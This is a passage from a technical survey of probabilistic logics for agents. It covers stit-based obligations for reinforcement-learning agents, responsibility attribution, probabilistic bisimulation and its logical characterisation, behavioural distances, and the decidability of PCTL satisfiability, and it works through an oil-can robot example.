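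This definition includes too much and too little, because it refers to chances but not to what the agent wants. Suppose the robot can grab, scoop or wait, and believes that the chances of getting hold of the can are 0.7, 0.6 and 0. By the definition, grabbing is an attempt to get hold of the can, but scooping is not, even if the robot scoops for that purpose. Grabbing also has a 0.1 chance of knocking the can over, while scooping and waiting have none, so a robot that grabs is also attempting to knock the can over.

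### Guarantees and beliefs

PATL's guarantees and Broersen's chances can differ widely for the same choice. If the robot is 90% sure that the cleaner will keep the floor dry, it believes that a grab will succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.67, while the guarantee is 0.4. The robot's estimate is the better guide if its belief is well founded, but the guarantee still holds if the belief is wrong.

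Suppose Ada is playing matching pennies and thinks the Devil will say "heads" with probability 0.8. She then believes that saying "heads" gives her a 0.8 chance of winning, although her belief doesn't guarantee her any chance of winning. Choosing by a fair coin toss would guarantee her a 1/2 chance. This is the average of her chances from the two options, so whatever she believes about the Devil, she believes at least one option gives her a chance of 1/2 or more. The chance she can guarantee is therefore a minimum for the best chance she believes she has.

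### Obligations for learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns a policy for an MDP by trying to maximise its total reward. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses stit logic to define such an agent's obligations as the conditions that its optimal actions guarantee. These conditions can include formulas of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which bound the probability that a run has a temporal property. An example is "with probability at least 0.5, the agent reaches the goal and avoids the pit".

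In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) translate an MDP into a stit model by unrolling the MDP into a tree, with a new node each time a run visits a state. Each action becomes the set of histories it leaves open, and the rewards determine the histories' values. Optimal policies in the MDP correspond exactly to optimal strategies in the stit model. To check an obligation, one can fix an optimal policy and check the PCTL formula on the resulting runs.

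Side effects are a problem here, as they are with attempts. If grabbing is the oil-can robot's best action, it ought to grab, but it also ought to see to it that the can is knocked over with probability at least 0.1. In *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), obligations also depend on the agent's beliefs, so two agents in the same situation can have different duties.

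Makarova and Abbas keep the agent's task separate from its norms. A home-care robot might get rewards for finishing its chores quickly, while a norm requires it to give medication after breakfast. They look for the policy with the highest expected reward that satisfies the norm. Their algorithm starts with any policy that satisfies the norm and goes through the states one by one, changing an action if this increases the expected reward and keeps the probability in the norm high enough. They state a theorem that the algorithm always stops, and that the resulting policy satisfies the norm and can't be improved by changing the action in any single state.

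The check in the published algorithm is too weak for this theorem. It compares the threshold with the probability of success from the state where the action changes, but the norm applies to the starting state. Suppose the oil-can robot must drink the oil with probability at least 0.6, and its policy of retrying without limit succeeds with probability 0.74375. In the held state it could also gulp, which earns more reward but succeeds with probability only 0.65. Since 0.65 is above 0.6, the algorithm accepts the change. But from the floor, where the robot starts, the probability of drinking falls to 0.875 × 0.65, or about 0.57, which violates the norm. Recomputing the probability from the starting state before each change would repair the proof.

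The experiments used MDPs small enough that the best policy could be found by trying every policy. With four states, the algorithm improved the expected reward from 69.98 to 71.05, the best possible. With six states, it stopped at 26.03, although a policy with an expected reward of 78.71 also satisfied the norm. The algorithm missed that policy because it differs in two states, and the algorithm changes only one at a time. Adding random changes helped it find better policies in such cases. But under a norm of reaching a goal without entering a hazard, at most 42 runs in 100 found the best policy.

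### Dividing responsibility for an outcome

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) proposes a measure of how much each agent contributed to an accident that several agents brought about together. It applies the measure to two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. They crash if neither stops. In fact neither brakes, so a crash is certain.

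For each group of agents, Mu and Najib calculate how likely the crash would be if the group acted as it did and everyone else did their best to prevent it:

| Cars that act as they did | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both | 1 |
| only the first | 0.6 |
| only the second | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

An agent's degree of responsibility is its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result in game theory. One adds the agents to the group one at a time, notes how much each raises the probability, and averages over all orders. The first car raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6 if added first and from 0.2 to 1 if added second, so its degree is (0.48 + 0.8)/2 = 0.64. The second car's degree is (0.08 + 0.4)/2 = 0.24. The first car bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. If the second car's brakes never failed, the degrees would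 be 0.4 for the first car and 0.6 for the second.

The degrees 0.64 and 0.24 add up to 0.88, the actual probability of a crash minus the 0.12 that nobody could have avoided. If both cars brake and still crash, each has degree 0. Mu and Najib prove that the degrees always add up in this way, that agents with equal contributions get equal degrees, and that an agent who makes no difference gets 0.

They also claim that responsibility can't decrease when the outcome becomes broader, as long as the broader outcome is avoidable, meaning that some choice gives it a probability below 1. Extending their example of a car at a T-junction shows that this is false. Turning left makes the car late for certain, and turning right makes it late with probability 0.2, so a car that turns left has a degree of responsibility of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for being late. Suppose that turning right also gets the car scratched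 with overall probability 0.5, but only when it arrives on time. The broader outcome "late or scratched" then has probability 1 after a left turn and 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 after a right turn, so the degree falls to 0.3.

Mu and Najib add bounds on these degrees to a version of PATL that has time limits and rewards, and show that checking a formula of the new logic takes only polynomial memory. They also define agents that subtract a penalty for responsibility from their rewards. For example, a car would weigh the time saved by not braking against its share of responsibility for a possible crash.

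## Which differences between agents' situations the formulas can detect

Suppose a robot has time to open a box and take one thing out of it. Action a opens the box, b takes oil from it, and c takes grease. In situation 1, the box contains either oil or grease, each with probability 1/2. In situation 2, it contains both with probability 1/2 and is otherwise empty. As a frame, the story has six states:

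| State | What the robot can do there |
|---|---|
| Situation 1 | a, which leads to "oil only" or "grease only" with probability 1/2 each |
| Situation 2 | a, which leads to "both" or "end" with probability 1/2 each |
| Oil only | b, which leads to "end" |
| Grease only | c, which leads to "end" |
| Both | b or c, each of which leads to "end" |
| End | nothing |

Each sequence of actions is as likely to be completed in one situation as in the other. The probability is 1 for a alone, 1/2 for a;b and for a;c, and 0 for any other non-empty sequence. A robot that must fix its whole plan in advance therefore has the same chance of completing it in either situation.

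In situation 1, a robot that looks into the box before choosing can take whatever is there, so it completes a second action with probability 1. It can do equally well without looking, by trying b and then trying c if b turns out to be impossible. In situation 2, looking doesn't help, and the probability is still 1/2.

The formula

⟨a⟩≥1/2 (⟨b⟩≥1 ⊤ ∧ ⟨c⟩≥1 ⊤)

distinguishes the two situations. It means that opening the box leads, with probability at least 1/2, to a state where the robot can take oil and can also take grease. It is true in situation 2 and false in situation 1, where that probability is 0. Nested bounds without a conjunction, such as ⟨a⟩≥1/2 ⟨b⟩≥1 ⊤, have the same truth value in both situations.

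### Probabilistic bisimulation

Larsen and Skou's definition of equivalent behaviour also distinguishes the two situations. Let T(s, a, C) be the probability that doing action a in state s leads to a state in the set C. A sorting of a frame's states into classes is a probabilistic bisimulation if T(s, a, C) = T(t, a, C) for every action a, every class C, and every two states s and t that share a class. Two states are bisimilar if some probabilistic bisimulation puts them in the same class.

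The definition adds up probabilities within each class. In an example from Panangaden (2016), *A Logical Characterization of Probabilistic Bisimulation*, action a leads from one state to three others with probability 1/3 each, and b is possible in two of the three. From another state, a leads with probability 2/3 to a single state where b is possible, and otherwise to a dead end. The two starting states are bisimilar because 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

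Blute and colleagues point out that we need to know the classes before we can add up the probabilities, but the probabilities determine the classes. In a finite frame, we can avoid this circularity by starting with all the states in one block and splitting blocks only when necessary. In each round, we compare the states' probabilities of moving into each current block under each action, and separate states whose probabilities differ.

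As an example, we add a sixth state to the oil-can frame, in which the full can stands on a rubber mat. When the robot grabs for the can on the mat, it succeeds with probability 0.7, knocks the can over with probability 0.1, and misses with probability 0.2, in which case the can slides onto the floor, still full. We can ignore waiting, which never splits a block because it leaves every state unchanged.

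1. At first there is one block with all six states. Grab leads into it with probability 1 from the floor and mat states and 0 from the others. Drink leads into it with probability 1 from the held state only. The block therefore splits into {floor, mat}, {held} and {knocked over, drank, spilled}.
2. From the floor, grab leads into these blocks with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The numbers for the mat are the same, and neither action is possible in the last block. Nothing splits, so these blocks are the classes.

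The floor and mat states are bisimilar even though a miss has a different result in each. If a grab from the mat never knocked the can over and missed with probability 0.3, the second round would have separated them.

The robot that has drunk the oil is in the same class as the robot that has spilled it, because the definition depends only on which actions are possible. If we also take propositions into account, we start with blocks of states in which the same propositions are true. The three states with an empty can are then separate from the start, while the floor and mat states stay together.

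In the box example, the first round separates every pair of states except situations 1 and 2. The second round separates those two because a leads to "both" with probability 0 in situation 1 and 1/2 in situation 2.

### The characterisation theorem

Two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas built from ⊤, conjunction and ⟨a⟩≥q. The formulas may also contain any propositions that matter in the frame.

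We prove by induction on the structure of formulas that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas. ⊤ is true at every state, and if φ and ψ each have the same truth value at any two bisimilar states, so does φ ∧ ψ. Suppose φ has the same truth value at any two bisimilar states. Then the set of states where φ is true is a union of bisimilarity classes. Action a leads from two bisimilar states into each class with the same probability, so P(a, φ) is the same at both. Therefore ⟨a⟩≥q φ has the same truth value at both states for every q.

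The converse requires a formula for every difference in behaviour. Clerc and colleagues give an elementary proof for frames in which each action has finitely many outcomes in each state. They group the states that satisfy the same formulas and show that this grouping is a bisimulation.

Suppose it is not. Then there are two states s and t in the same group, and an action a that has different probabilities of leading from s and from t into some group. Call a group D higher than C if the states in D satisfy every formula that is true in C and at least one more. Among the groups that a reaches with different probabilities from s and t, choose a group C with no other such group higher than it. For every group that a can reach, except C and those higher than C, there is a formula that is true in C but false in that group. Let φ be the conjunction of these formulas.

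Among the groups that a can reach, φ is true only in C and in higher groups, so P(a, φ) is the total probability of C and the higher groups. The higher groups have the same probabilities from s as from t, but C does not, so P(a, φ) differs between s and t. We can choose a bound q that only the larger value reaches. The formula ⟨a⟩≥q φ is then true at one of the two states and false at the other, which is impossible if they are in the same group.

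In the box example, "both" serves as C in the proof. The formula ⟨c⟩≥1 ⊤ is true at "both" and false at "oil only", and ⟨b⟩≥1 ⊤ is true at "both" and false at "grease only". Their conjunction, with q = 1/2, gives the formula that distinguished the two situations.

The theorem doesn't need negation, although the corresponding theorem for plain arrows does. Suppose the action a can lead from u either to a state where b is possible or to a dead end, while from v it can lead only to the first of these. With plain arrows, any formula built from ⊤, conjunction and diamonds has the same truth value at u and v. A formula with negation, such as ⟨a⟩¬⟨b⟩⊤, can distinguish them, since it is true only at u. With probabilities, any chance of a dead end lowers the chance of reaching the state where b is possible, so ⟨a⟩≥1 ⟨b⟩≥1 ⊤ is true at v and false at u.

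Disjunction can also take the place of conjunction, as Bernardo and Miculan (2016), in *Disjunctive Probabilistic Modal Logic is Enough for Bisimilarity on Reactive Probabilistic Systems*, proved. They explain that one can often turn a distinguishing formula with conjunctions into one with disjunctions by raising some of its bounds. In the box example, raising 1/2 to 1 gives

⟨a⟩≥1 (⟨b⟩≥1 ⊤ ∨ ⟨c⟩≥1 ⊤),

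which is true in situation 1 and false in situation 2. This works because the box contains oil with probability 1/2 in both situations, and likewise grease. If it is less likely to contain both, it must be more likely to contain at least one of them. The new formula also expresses the advantage of situation 1 for a robot that can look.

Some comparisons require both conjunction and disjunction. A state t simulates a state s if, roughly, t can match everything s can do with at least the same probability. Clerc and colleagues prove that t simulates s exactly when t satisfies every formula that s satisfies, among those built from ⊤, ∧, ∨ and bounds. Situation 2 satisfies every formula without disjunction that situation 1 satisfies, but it doesn't simulate situation 1 because it fails the formula with the disjunction.

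### How general the theorem is

Larsen and Skou's original theorem applied to frames with discrete states. According to Clerc and colleagues, it assumed that all non-zero transition probabilities were above a fixed minimum, which limits how many outcomes an action can have. Panangaden describes a stronger assumption, that all probabilities are multiples of a fixed number. The oil-can frame meets both conditions, since its probabilities are multiples of 0.05. Their logic also had a formula for the absence of transitions.

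Josée Desharnais, Abbas Edalat and Prakash Panangaden removed these restrictions. Their theorem needs no negative formulas, allows infinitely many outcomes, and covers continuous state spaces that are analytic, a condition that the real line and most other familiar spaces satisfy.

The definition of bisimulation has to change for a continuum of states. Suppose that a push in state p moves the can to a random point between 0 and 1, while in state q the robot cannot push at all. Suppose also that p and q form one class and every other state has a class of its own. Each class has probability 0 from both p and q, so the original definition would count p and q as bisimilar. The revised definition compares the probabilities of all measurable sets made up of whole classes. One of these sets is the interval from 0 to 1, which has probability 1 from p and 0 from q.

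The proof for continuous spaces uses a theorem by Eugene Dynkin. If two measures have the same total and agree on a family of sets that contains the intersection of any two of its members, they agree on every set built from the family using complements and countable unions. Here the family consists of the sets that formulas define, and it contains the intersections because the logic has conjunction.

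This argument also requires a countable set of formulas, and so a countable set of action labels. Clerc and colleagues show that the theorem can fail otherwise. Their counterexample has a label for every real number from 0 to 1, which we can think of as codes for a lock. Any action in state p sets the lock to a random code between 0 and 1/2, and any action in state q sets it to a random code between 1/2 and 1. After that, only the action whose number matches the code is possible.

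A formula can mention only finitely many codes, and the probability that the lock has one of them is 0. So p and q satisfy the same formulas. But they are not bisimilar, because locks with different codes allow different actions, and only p leads with probability 1 to a lock whose code is in the lower half.

The theorem holds for any number of labels if the state space is Polish (a class that includes the real line) and each action's probabilities vary continuously with the state. The lock violates this condition because the slightest change to a code x drops the probability that action x works from 1 to 0. With continuous probabilities, a difference between two states persists when both change slightly. Clerc and colleagues use this to show that some countable set of labels is enough to detect every difference.

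### Several distributions for one action

The theorem also relies on each action having at most one distribution in each state. Suppose robot A's floor is dry or greasy, as in the earlier example, while robot B's may also be sandy:

| Floor | Held | Missed | Knocked over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Greasy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sandy | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The natural way to extend ⟨grab⟩≥q φ is to count it as true if at least one possible distribution gives φ probability q or more. Robots A and B then satisfy the same formulas, because the probability of any outcome or combination of outcomes on the sandy floor is no higher than the larger of its probabilities on the other two floors. For example, the can stays full with probability 0.9 on a dry floor, 0.8 on a greasy one and 0.9 on a sandy one.

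The robots are still not bisimilar, because robot A has no distribution that matches the sandy floor. Even a scheduler that chose randomly between the dry and greasy floors couldn't produce one. To make the chance of a miss 0.4, it would have to choose the greasy floor every time, and the can would then stay full with probability only 0.8.

Parma and Segala, in *Logical Characterizations of Bisimulations for Discrete Probabilistic Systems*, solve the problem by evaluating formulas on distributions. Their formula [φ]p is true of a distribution that gives φ probability at least p, and ◇a ψ is true at a state if some a-transition leads to a distribution where ψ is true. The formula

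◇grab ([*full* ∧ ¬*holding*]0.4 ∧ [*full*]0.9)

is true for robot B and false for robot A, because both bounds must hold for the same distribution. By contrast, ⟨grab⟩≥0.4 (*full* ∧ ¬*holding*) ∧ ⟨grab⟩≥0.9 *full* is true for both robots. For robot A, the greasy floor satisfies the first half and the dry floor satisfies the second.

Parma and Segala prove that two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas of this logic, which allows infinite conjunctions for frames with infinitely many states. In a variant, ◇ also covers the mixtures a scheduler can produce. Hennessy gets a similar result with an operator that splits a distribution into two parts of given weights and applies a separate formula to each. When every action has at most one distribution in each state, the simpler formulas are enough, as *Characterising Probabilistic Processes Logically* (2010) also notes.

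### Small differences and behavioural distances

Fijalkow and colleagues describe bisimilarity as a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, who start from a pair of states. Spoiler tries to show that the states differ by choosing an action and a set of states that the action is more likely to reach from one than from the other. Duplicator answers with one state inside the set and one outside it, claiming that these two are bisimilar, and the game continues from that new pair. A player who cannot move loses, and Duplicator wins if the game never ends. The starting states are bisimilar exactly when Duplicator can always win.

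In the box example, Spoiler can choose a and the set containing only "both", which has probability 0 in situation 1 and 1/2 in situation 2. Duplicator must pick "both" and some other state, perhaps "oil only". Spoiler then chooses c and the set of all states, since c is possible in "both" but not in "oil only". No state lies outside the set, so Duplicator loses.

The players can check each difference in probability by trying the action many times from both states. Deng and Feng (2017) also connect bisimilarity with experiments. In *Probabilistic bisimilarity as testing equivalence*, they give an elementary proof that bisimilarity coincides with a simple form of equivalence under tests for finite reactive frames.

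If a grab from the mat succeeded with probability 0.69 instead of 0.7, and missed with probability 0.21, the floor and mat states would no longer be bisimilar, even though a tester would need thousands of grabs to notice the difference. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) treats this sensitivity as a serious drawback, because the probabilities in a model are often estimates from experiments.

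One reply is to measure how much two states differ. Giacalone and colleagues proposed such behavioural distances, and Desharnais and colleagues introduced the most studied one. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar. Fatmi and colleagues define it for Markov chains with labelled states and no choice of action. An agent with a fixed memoryless policy gives such a chain, where each state is labelled with the propositions true there.

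Suppose we run the chain from two states side by side, linking the random outcomes of the two runs in any way that leaves each run's own probabilities unchanged. The distance between the states is the lowest probability, over all such linkings, that the runs ever have different labels at the same step.

Fatmi and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that lands tails with probability 5/8, where each is tossed until it lands tails. The best link makes both coins land tails with probability 1/2 and both land heads with probability 3/8. In the remaining 1/8 of cases only the biased coin lands tails, so the labels differ. If both land heads, the comparison starts again. The distance d therefore satisfies

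d = 1/8 + (3/8) × d,

which gives d = 1/5.

Suppose the oil-can robot's policy is to grab the can whenever it is full and not in the gripper, and to drink when holding it. We can link the grabs from the floor and the mat so that they have the same result with probability 0.99, and with probability 0.01 the robot gets hold of the can from the floor but misses it from the mat. The distance between the two situations is therefore 0.01, so a change too small to notice in a few hundred grabs no longer makes them simply "different" instead of "equivalent".

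The distance also limits how much a formula's value can differ between the two states. In a logic whose formulas take values from 0 to 1, the distance is the supremum of these differences over all formulas. For example, the robot's chance of ever drinking the oil is 0.74375 from the floor and about 0.7427 from the mat, a difference well below 0.01.

The distance can jump after a tiny change. Suppose two grippers always miss and never knock the can over, so their distance is 0. If one of them instead succeeds once in a million attempts, a robot that keeps trying will eventually get hold of the can with probability 1, and the distance becomes 1. The jump reflects a real difference in the long run, but someone who estimated both success rates as 0 would have treated the grippers as equivalent. Fatmi and colleagues, who give a similar example with coins, mention another distance that doesn't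 jump but can be very small for states whose long-term behaviour is completely different.

They therefore define a stricter equivalence, robust bisimilarity. Two states are robustly bisimilar if some way of linking their runs brings both to the very same state with probability 1. Once the runs have met, they can stay together, so small errors cannot keep adding up. The floor and mat states are robustly bisimilar if their grabs have equal probabilities, because linked grabs lead to the same state after one step. The two grippers that always miss are not, because their runs stay in separate states forever.

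The 2025 paper proved that the distance between robustly bisimilar states stays small under any small enough change in the probabilities. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, proved the converse, that if two bisimilar states are not robustly bisimilar, arbitrarily small changes can make the distance jump. They also extended the analysis to states that are not bisimilar. In one of their examples, two pairs of states both have distance 0.05, but as the probabilities change, one distance grows gradually and the other jumps to 1. An algorithm in the paper decides in polynomial time whether a pair's distance can jump.

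## What can be proved and what can be decided

An engineer who knows some bounds on the probabilities of an action's outcomes may want to know whether another claim follows from them. The engineer can try to prove the claim or run a program that looks for a counterexample, a model in which the bounds hold and the claim is false. Both methods work for bounds on single actions, but neither can settle every question in the temporal logic PCTL.

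### Axioms for the bounded modality

A proof system consists of axioms, which need no proof, and rules for deriving further formulas. In *Strong Completeness for Markovian Logics*, Kozen, Mardare and Panangaden add the following axioms and rules to those of propositional logic. They leave out the action labels, so a logic with several actions needs a copy of these axioms and rules for each action.

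| Name | Axiom or rule | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | ⟨a⟩≥0 φ | No probability is negative |
| Total | ⟨a⟩≥r ⊤ | The action always leads somewhere |
| Exclusion | ⟨a⟩≥r φ → ¬⟨a⟩≥s ¬φ, if r + s > 1 | φ and ¬φ cannot have probabilities that add up to more than 1 |
| Lower sums | ⟨a⟩≥r (φ ∧ ψ) ∧ ⟨a⟩≥s (φ ∧ ¬ψ) → ⟨a⟩≥r+s φ, if r + s ≤ 1 | If φ splits into two cases, their lower bounds add up |
| Upper sums | ¬⟨a⟩≥r (φ ∧ ψ) ∧ ¬⟨a⟩≥s (φ ∧ ¬ψ) → ¬⟨a⟩≥r+s φ, if r + s ≤ 1 | If the two cases have probabilities below r and s, φ has probability below r + s |
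| Weakening | From φ → ψ, derive ⟨a⟩≥r φ → ⟨a⟩≥r ψ | A weaker outcome is at least as likely |
| Limit | From ⟨a⟩≥r φ for every rational r below s, derive ⟨a⟩≥s φ | A probability that reaches every number below s reaches s |

The Total axiom is false where an action cannot be executed. For frames whose totals can be anything from 0 to 1, Kozen and colleagues replace it with ⟨a⟩≥r ⊥ → ⊥, which means no action can lead to a contradiction with positive probability. They print this axiom for every r, but at r = 0 it conflicts with the Zero axiom, so r has to be above 0. In the oil-can frame the total is always 0 or 1, which we can express by adding ⟨a⟩≥r ⊤ → ⟨a⟩≥1 ⊤ for every r above 0.

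As an example, we can derive a case of the conjunction law for lower bounds. After a grab by the clumsier robot, the can stays full and the gripper stays sound, each with probability at least 0.9. We want to show that both happen with probability at least 0.8, starting with the slightly weaker bound of 0.79.

1. Suppose that ⟨grab⟩≥0.79 (*full* ∧ *sound*) is false.
2. Then ⟨grab⟩≥0.11 (*full* ∧ ¬*sound*) must be true. Otherwise the Upper sums axiom would make ⟨grab⟩≥0.9 *full* false, because 0.79 + 0.11 = 0.9.
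3. By Weakening, ⟨grab⟩≥0.11 ¬*sound* is true.
4. But ⟨grab⟩≥0.9 *sound* is true as well, and 0.9 + 0.11 is more than 1, which contradicts the Exclusion axiom.

So the bound of 0.79 holds. The same argument works for 0.799, with 0.101 in place of 0.11, and for every other number below 0.8. It fails at 0.8 because 0.9 + 0.1 is exactly 1, so the Exclusion axiom doesn't apply. But once we have the bound for every number below 0.8, we can use the Limit rule to derive it for 0.8.

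### Why some proofs need infinitely many premises

The Limit rule is unusual in having infinitely many premises, but a system needs some rule of this kind to prove everything that follows from an infinite set of formulas. The set containing ⟨a⟩≥r p for every rational r below 1/2, together with ¬⟨a⟩≥1/2 p, shows why. No state satisfies the whole set, since a probability that is at least every number below 1/2 is at least 1/2. But every finite part of the set has a model. If the largest r in it is 0.499, for example, a state where P(a, p) = 0.4995 satisfies all of it. A logic is compact if a set of formulas has a model whenever all its finite parts do, so this logic is not compact.

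An ordinary, or finitary, proof uses only finitely many premises. The bounds below 1/2 together entail ⟨a⟩≥1/2 p, but any finite set of them is also true at some state where P(a, p) is just below 1/2, so a sound finitary system cannot prove ⟨a⟩≥1/2 p from them. A *strongly* complete system proves every consequence of every set of premises, including infinite sets, so no sound finitary system here is strongly complete. It can at best be *weakly* complete, which means that it proves every valid formula (one that is true at every state of every model). Weak completeness also covers conclusions from a finite list of premises, because we can join the list into one formula.

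We can't write out infinitely many proofs, but a single argument can cover them all, as the argument for the numbers below 0.8 did. If an agent's designer gives it a finite description, strong completeness makes no difference to what follows from that description.

The Limit rule in the table is simplified. The full rule allows other bounds in front, so that from ⟨b⟩≥q ⟨a⟩≥r φ for every r below s, one can derive ⟨b⟩≥q ⟨a⟩≥s φ. To see why, consider the set of states where P(a, φ) is at least r. As r rises towards s, this set shrinks, and the states that stay in it for every r below s are exactly those where P(a, φ) is at least s. If b reaches each of these sets with probability at least q, it also reaches the states they all share with probability at least q. This follows from countable additivity, the law that the probabilities of a countable list of separate events add up.

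Earlier systems secured countable additivity with a stronger rule, which has a separate instance for every suitable set of formulas, and there are uncountably many such sets. Because of this, earlier authors had to assume a step in the completeness proof. The proof builds a model whose states are maximally consistent sets, meaning consistent sets of formulas that would become inconsistent if any other formula were added, and it needs every consistent set to be part of a maximally consistent one. An instance of the new rule depends only on one formula and a finite list of rational numbers, so there are countably many instances. This allowed Kozen and colleagues to prove that step, using a lemma by Helena Rasiowa and Roman Sikorski.

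Logan's PEDAL has a similar rule with infinitely many premises. In Lapenta's *A logic for weighted Markov chains*, a modal formula stands for an expected value after one step. The logic's basic calculus is finitary and complete for a class of algebras, but completeness for Markov chains requires an extra rule of this kind, with countably many premises.

### Turning a question into inequalities

A program can decide whether a description K entails a formula ψ by testing whether K and ¬ψ are satisfiable together, meaning that some state of some model makes both true. If they are not, K entails ψ. The tableau method tests satisfiability by building a tree. A conjunction on a branch adds both its parts to that branch, and a disjunction splits the branch in two. A branch closes when it contains a contradiction.

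In their 2012 logic, Rens and colleagues tried to handle probabilities with tableau rules alone, including rules for adding and subtracting exact values. They proved that the method was sound, but could only conjecture that it was complete and always terminated. For Stochastic Decision Logic (SDL), they used the tableau only to break up formulas. The statements left on each open branch then become a system of equations and inequalities whose unknowns are the probabilities. If no open branch has a solvable system, the original formula is unsatisfiable.

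Suppose we want to know whether P(a, p) ≥ 0.7 and P(a, ¬p) ≥ 0.4 can both be true in one state. If p is the only proposition, SDL has just two states, one where p is true and one where it is false. Let x and y be the unknown probabilities that a leads to them. The tableau breaks the conjunction into its two bounds, which leaves one open branch, because neither bound is the negation of the other. The system for this branch is:

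- x ≥ 0.7
- y ≥ 0.4
- x + y is 0 or 1.

The first two lines give x + y ≥ 1.1, so there is no solution and the branch closes. Hence ⟨a⟩≥0.7 p entails ¬⟨a⟩≥0.4 ¬p, which also follows from the Exclusion axiom.

When a system has a solution, the solution describes a counterexample. For instance, ⟨a⟩≥0.7 p does not entail ⟨a⟩≥0.3 ¬p. The system for this case requires x ≥ 0.7 and y < 0.3, with the same condition on the total. One solution is x = 0.8 and y = 0.2.

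Rens and colleagues write the condition on the total as x + y = ⌈x + y⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. They intend this to force the total to be 0 or 1, but it also allows 2. With x = y = 1, the system for our contradictory pair would have a solution, and the procedure would miss the contradiction. Adding x + y ≤ 1 fixes this. Another fix is to try totals of 0 and 1 as separate cases, which avoids rounding.

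The systems can be large, because n propositions give 2ⁿ states and each action has an unknown for every pair of states. SDL's oil-can model has two propositions, which gives 16 unknowns per action.

### Why SDL's inequalities are not linear

If a formula only bounds the probabilities of single actions, every inequality is linear, which means that no unknown multiplies another. Belief updates are different, because they multiply and divide probabilities. In the published example, the robot grabs the can, weighs it and reads "medium". Let m be the unknown probability of reading "medium" when a full can is in the gripper. The robot's belief that it is holding the can is then

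(0.8m + 0.03) / (0.8m + 0.0633).

The query is whether this is above 0.85. Multiplying out gives a linear inequality in the single unknown m, which holds when m > 0.1986, so the designer's specification that m is at least 0.2 is just enough. But if the designer also left open the probability g that a grab ends with a full can in the gripper, the term 0.8m would become the nonlinear term g × m. Unknown initial beliefs can add a third factor, and each further update multiplies by new unknowns.

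Alfred Tarski showed that a program can decide, for any system of polynomial inequalities, whether it has a solution in the real numbers. Rens and colleagues proved that their procedure always finishes with the correct answer, but left its complexity open.

### The cost of nesting

Fagin and colleagues proved that satisfiability is NP-complete for linear inequalities about one probability distribution, which makes it no harder, in this sense, than satisfiability in propositional logic. As in the many-valued logics of Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, only a few states need positive probability, so a short list of states and numbers can show that a formula is satisfiable.

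For nested bounds such as ⟨a⟩≥0.7 ⟨b⟩≥0.85 φ, the program must look further ahead. It can again check the next states one at a time, and the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for those many-valued logics over finitely branching frames.

*Dynamic Probability Logic* (Chopoghloo, Heidarpoor and Pourmahdian, 2024) combines nested probability bounds with an operator ○, where ○φ means that φ is true in the next state, and a fixed function determines that state. In effect, the agent has one action with random outcomes and another whose outcome is certain.

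Every satisfiable formula has a finite model. To see why, suppose that all the bounds in a formula are multiples of 0.1. Infinitely many formulas have the same propositions, bounds that are multiples of 0.1, and no deeper nesting than the original, but they have only finitely many different meanings. Sorting states by which of these formulas they satisfy therefore gives finitely many kinds of state, which can serve as the states of a model.

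To decide satisfiability, Chopoghloo and colleagues replace each bound that comes after ○ with a new proposition, and then solve linear inequalities for the bounds that remain. The published replacement has a gap, because it makes the new proposition equivalent to the bound at the present moment, not at the later one. The contradictory pair from before shows the problem. The formula

○⟨a⟩≥0.7 p ∧ ○⟨a⟩≥0.4 ¬p

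is unsatisfiable, but after the replacement it becomes satisfiable. The logic is decidable all the same. The two kinds of change don't affect each other, so one can collect the requirements for each moment and test each collection separately.

If a logic is decidable, it has a weakly complete finitary system, because one could take every valid formula as an axiom and use a program to recognise them. Chopoghloo and colleagues use a form of the Limit rule even in their weakly complete system. Their strongly complete system uses the version of the rule with other bounds in front. The two systems prove the same valid formulas and differ only in what they can derive from infinite sets of premises.

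### Where PCTL crosses the border

In PCTL, P(F *drank*) ≥ 0.7 means that the robot eventually drinks the oil with probability at least 0.7. The models of PCTL formulas are Markov chains, and checking a formula in a given finite chain takes polynomial time. A designer might also want to know whether a list of requirements is consistent, meaning that some chain satisfies them all. For more than 30 years, no one knew whether an algorithm could always answer this.

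No algorithm can decide whether any given formula of probabilistic computational tree logic (PCTL) is satisfiable. Chodil and Kučera proved this for finite models in *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable* (2024) and for models of any size in *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (2025). The second result holds even if the only temporal operators are F ("eventually") and G ("always"). *The Satisfiability Problem for Unbounded Fragments of Probabilistic CTL* (2018) reports an earlier negative result that covers only models with a limit on the number of successors of each state.

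The two problems are different because some PCTL formulas have only infinite models. Suppose a robot keeps lifting a can and putting it back. It knocks the can over with probability 1/4 on the first lift, 1/8 on the second, and so on, halving each time. An accident always remains possible, yet with probability 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × …, or about 0.58, it never happens. PCTL can express this combination:

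P(G(¬*knocked* ∧ P(F *knocked*) > 0)) > 0.

No finite chain satisfies the formula. If an accident is possible from each of finitely many states, then there is a number of steps n and a probability p > 0 such that, from any of these states, an accident happens within n steps with probability at least p. A run that stays among these states forever faces this risk every n steps, so it avoids an accident with probability 0.

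Infinite models are not what makes PCTL undecidable, though. The formula above belongs to qualitative PCTL, where the only conditions on probabilities are = 0, > 0, < 1 and = 1, and satisfiability is decidable there. The jump comes from combining requirements that hold forever with exact probabilities over more than one step:

| Language | Requirements that hold forever | Exact probabilities over several steps | Is satisfiability decidable? |
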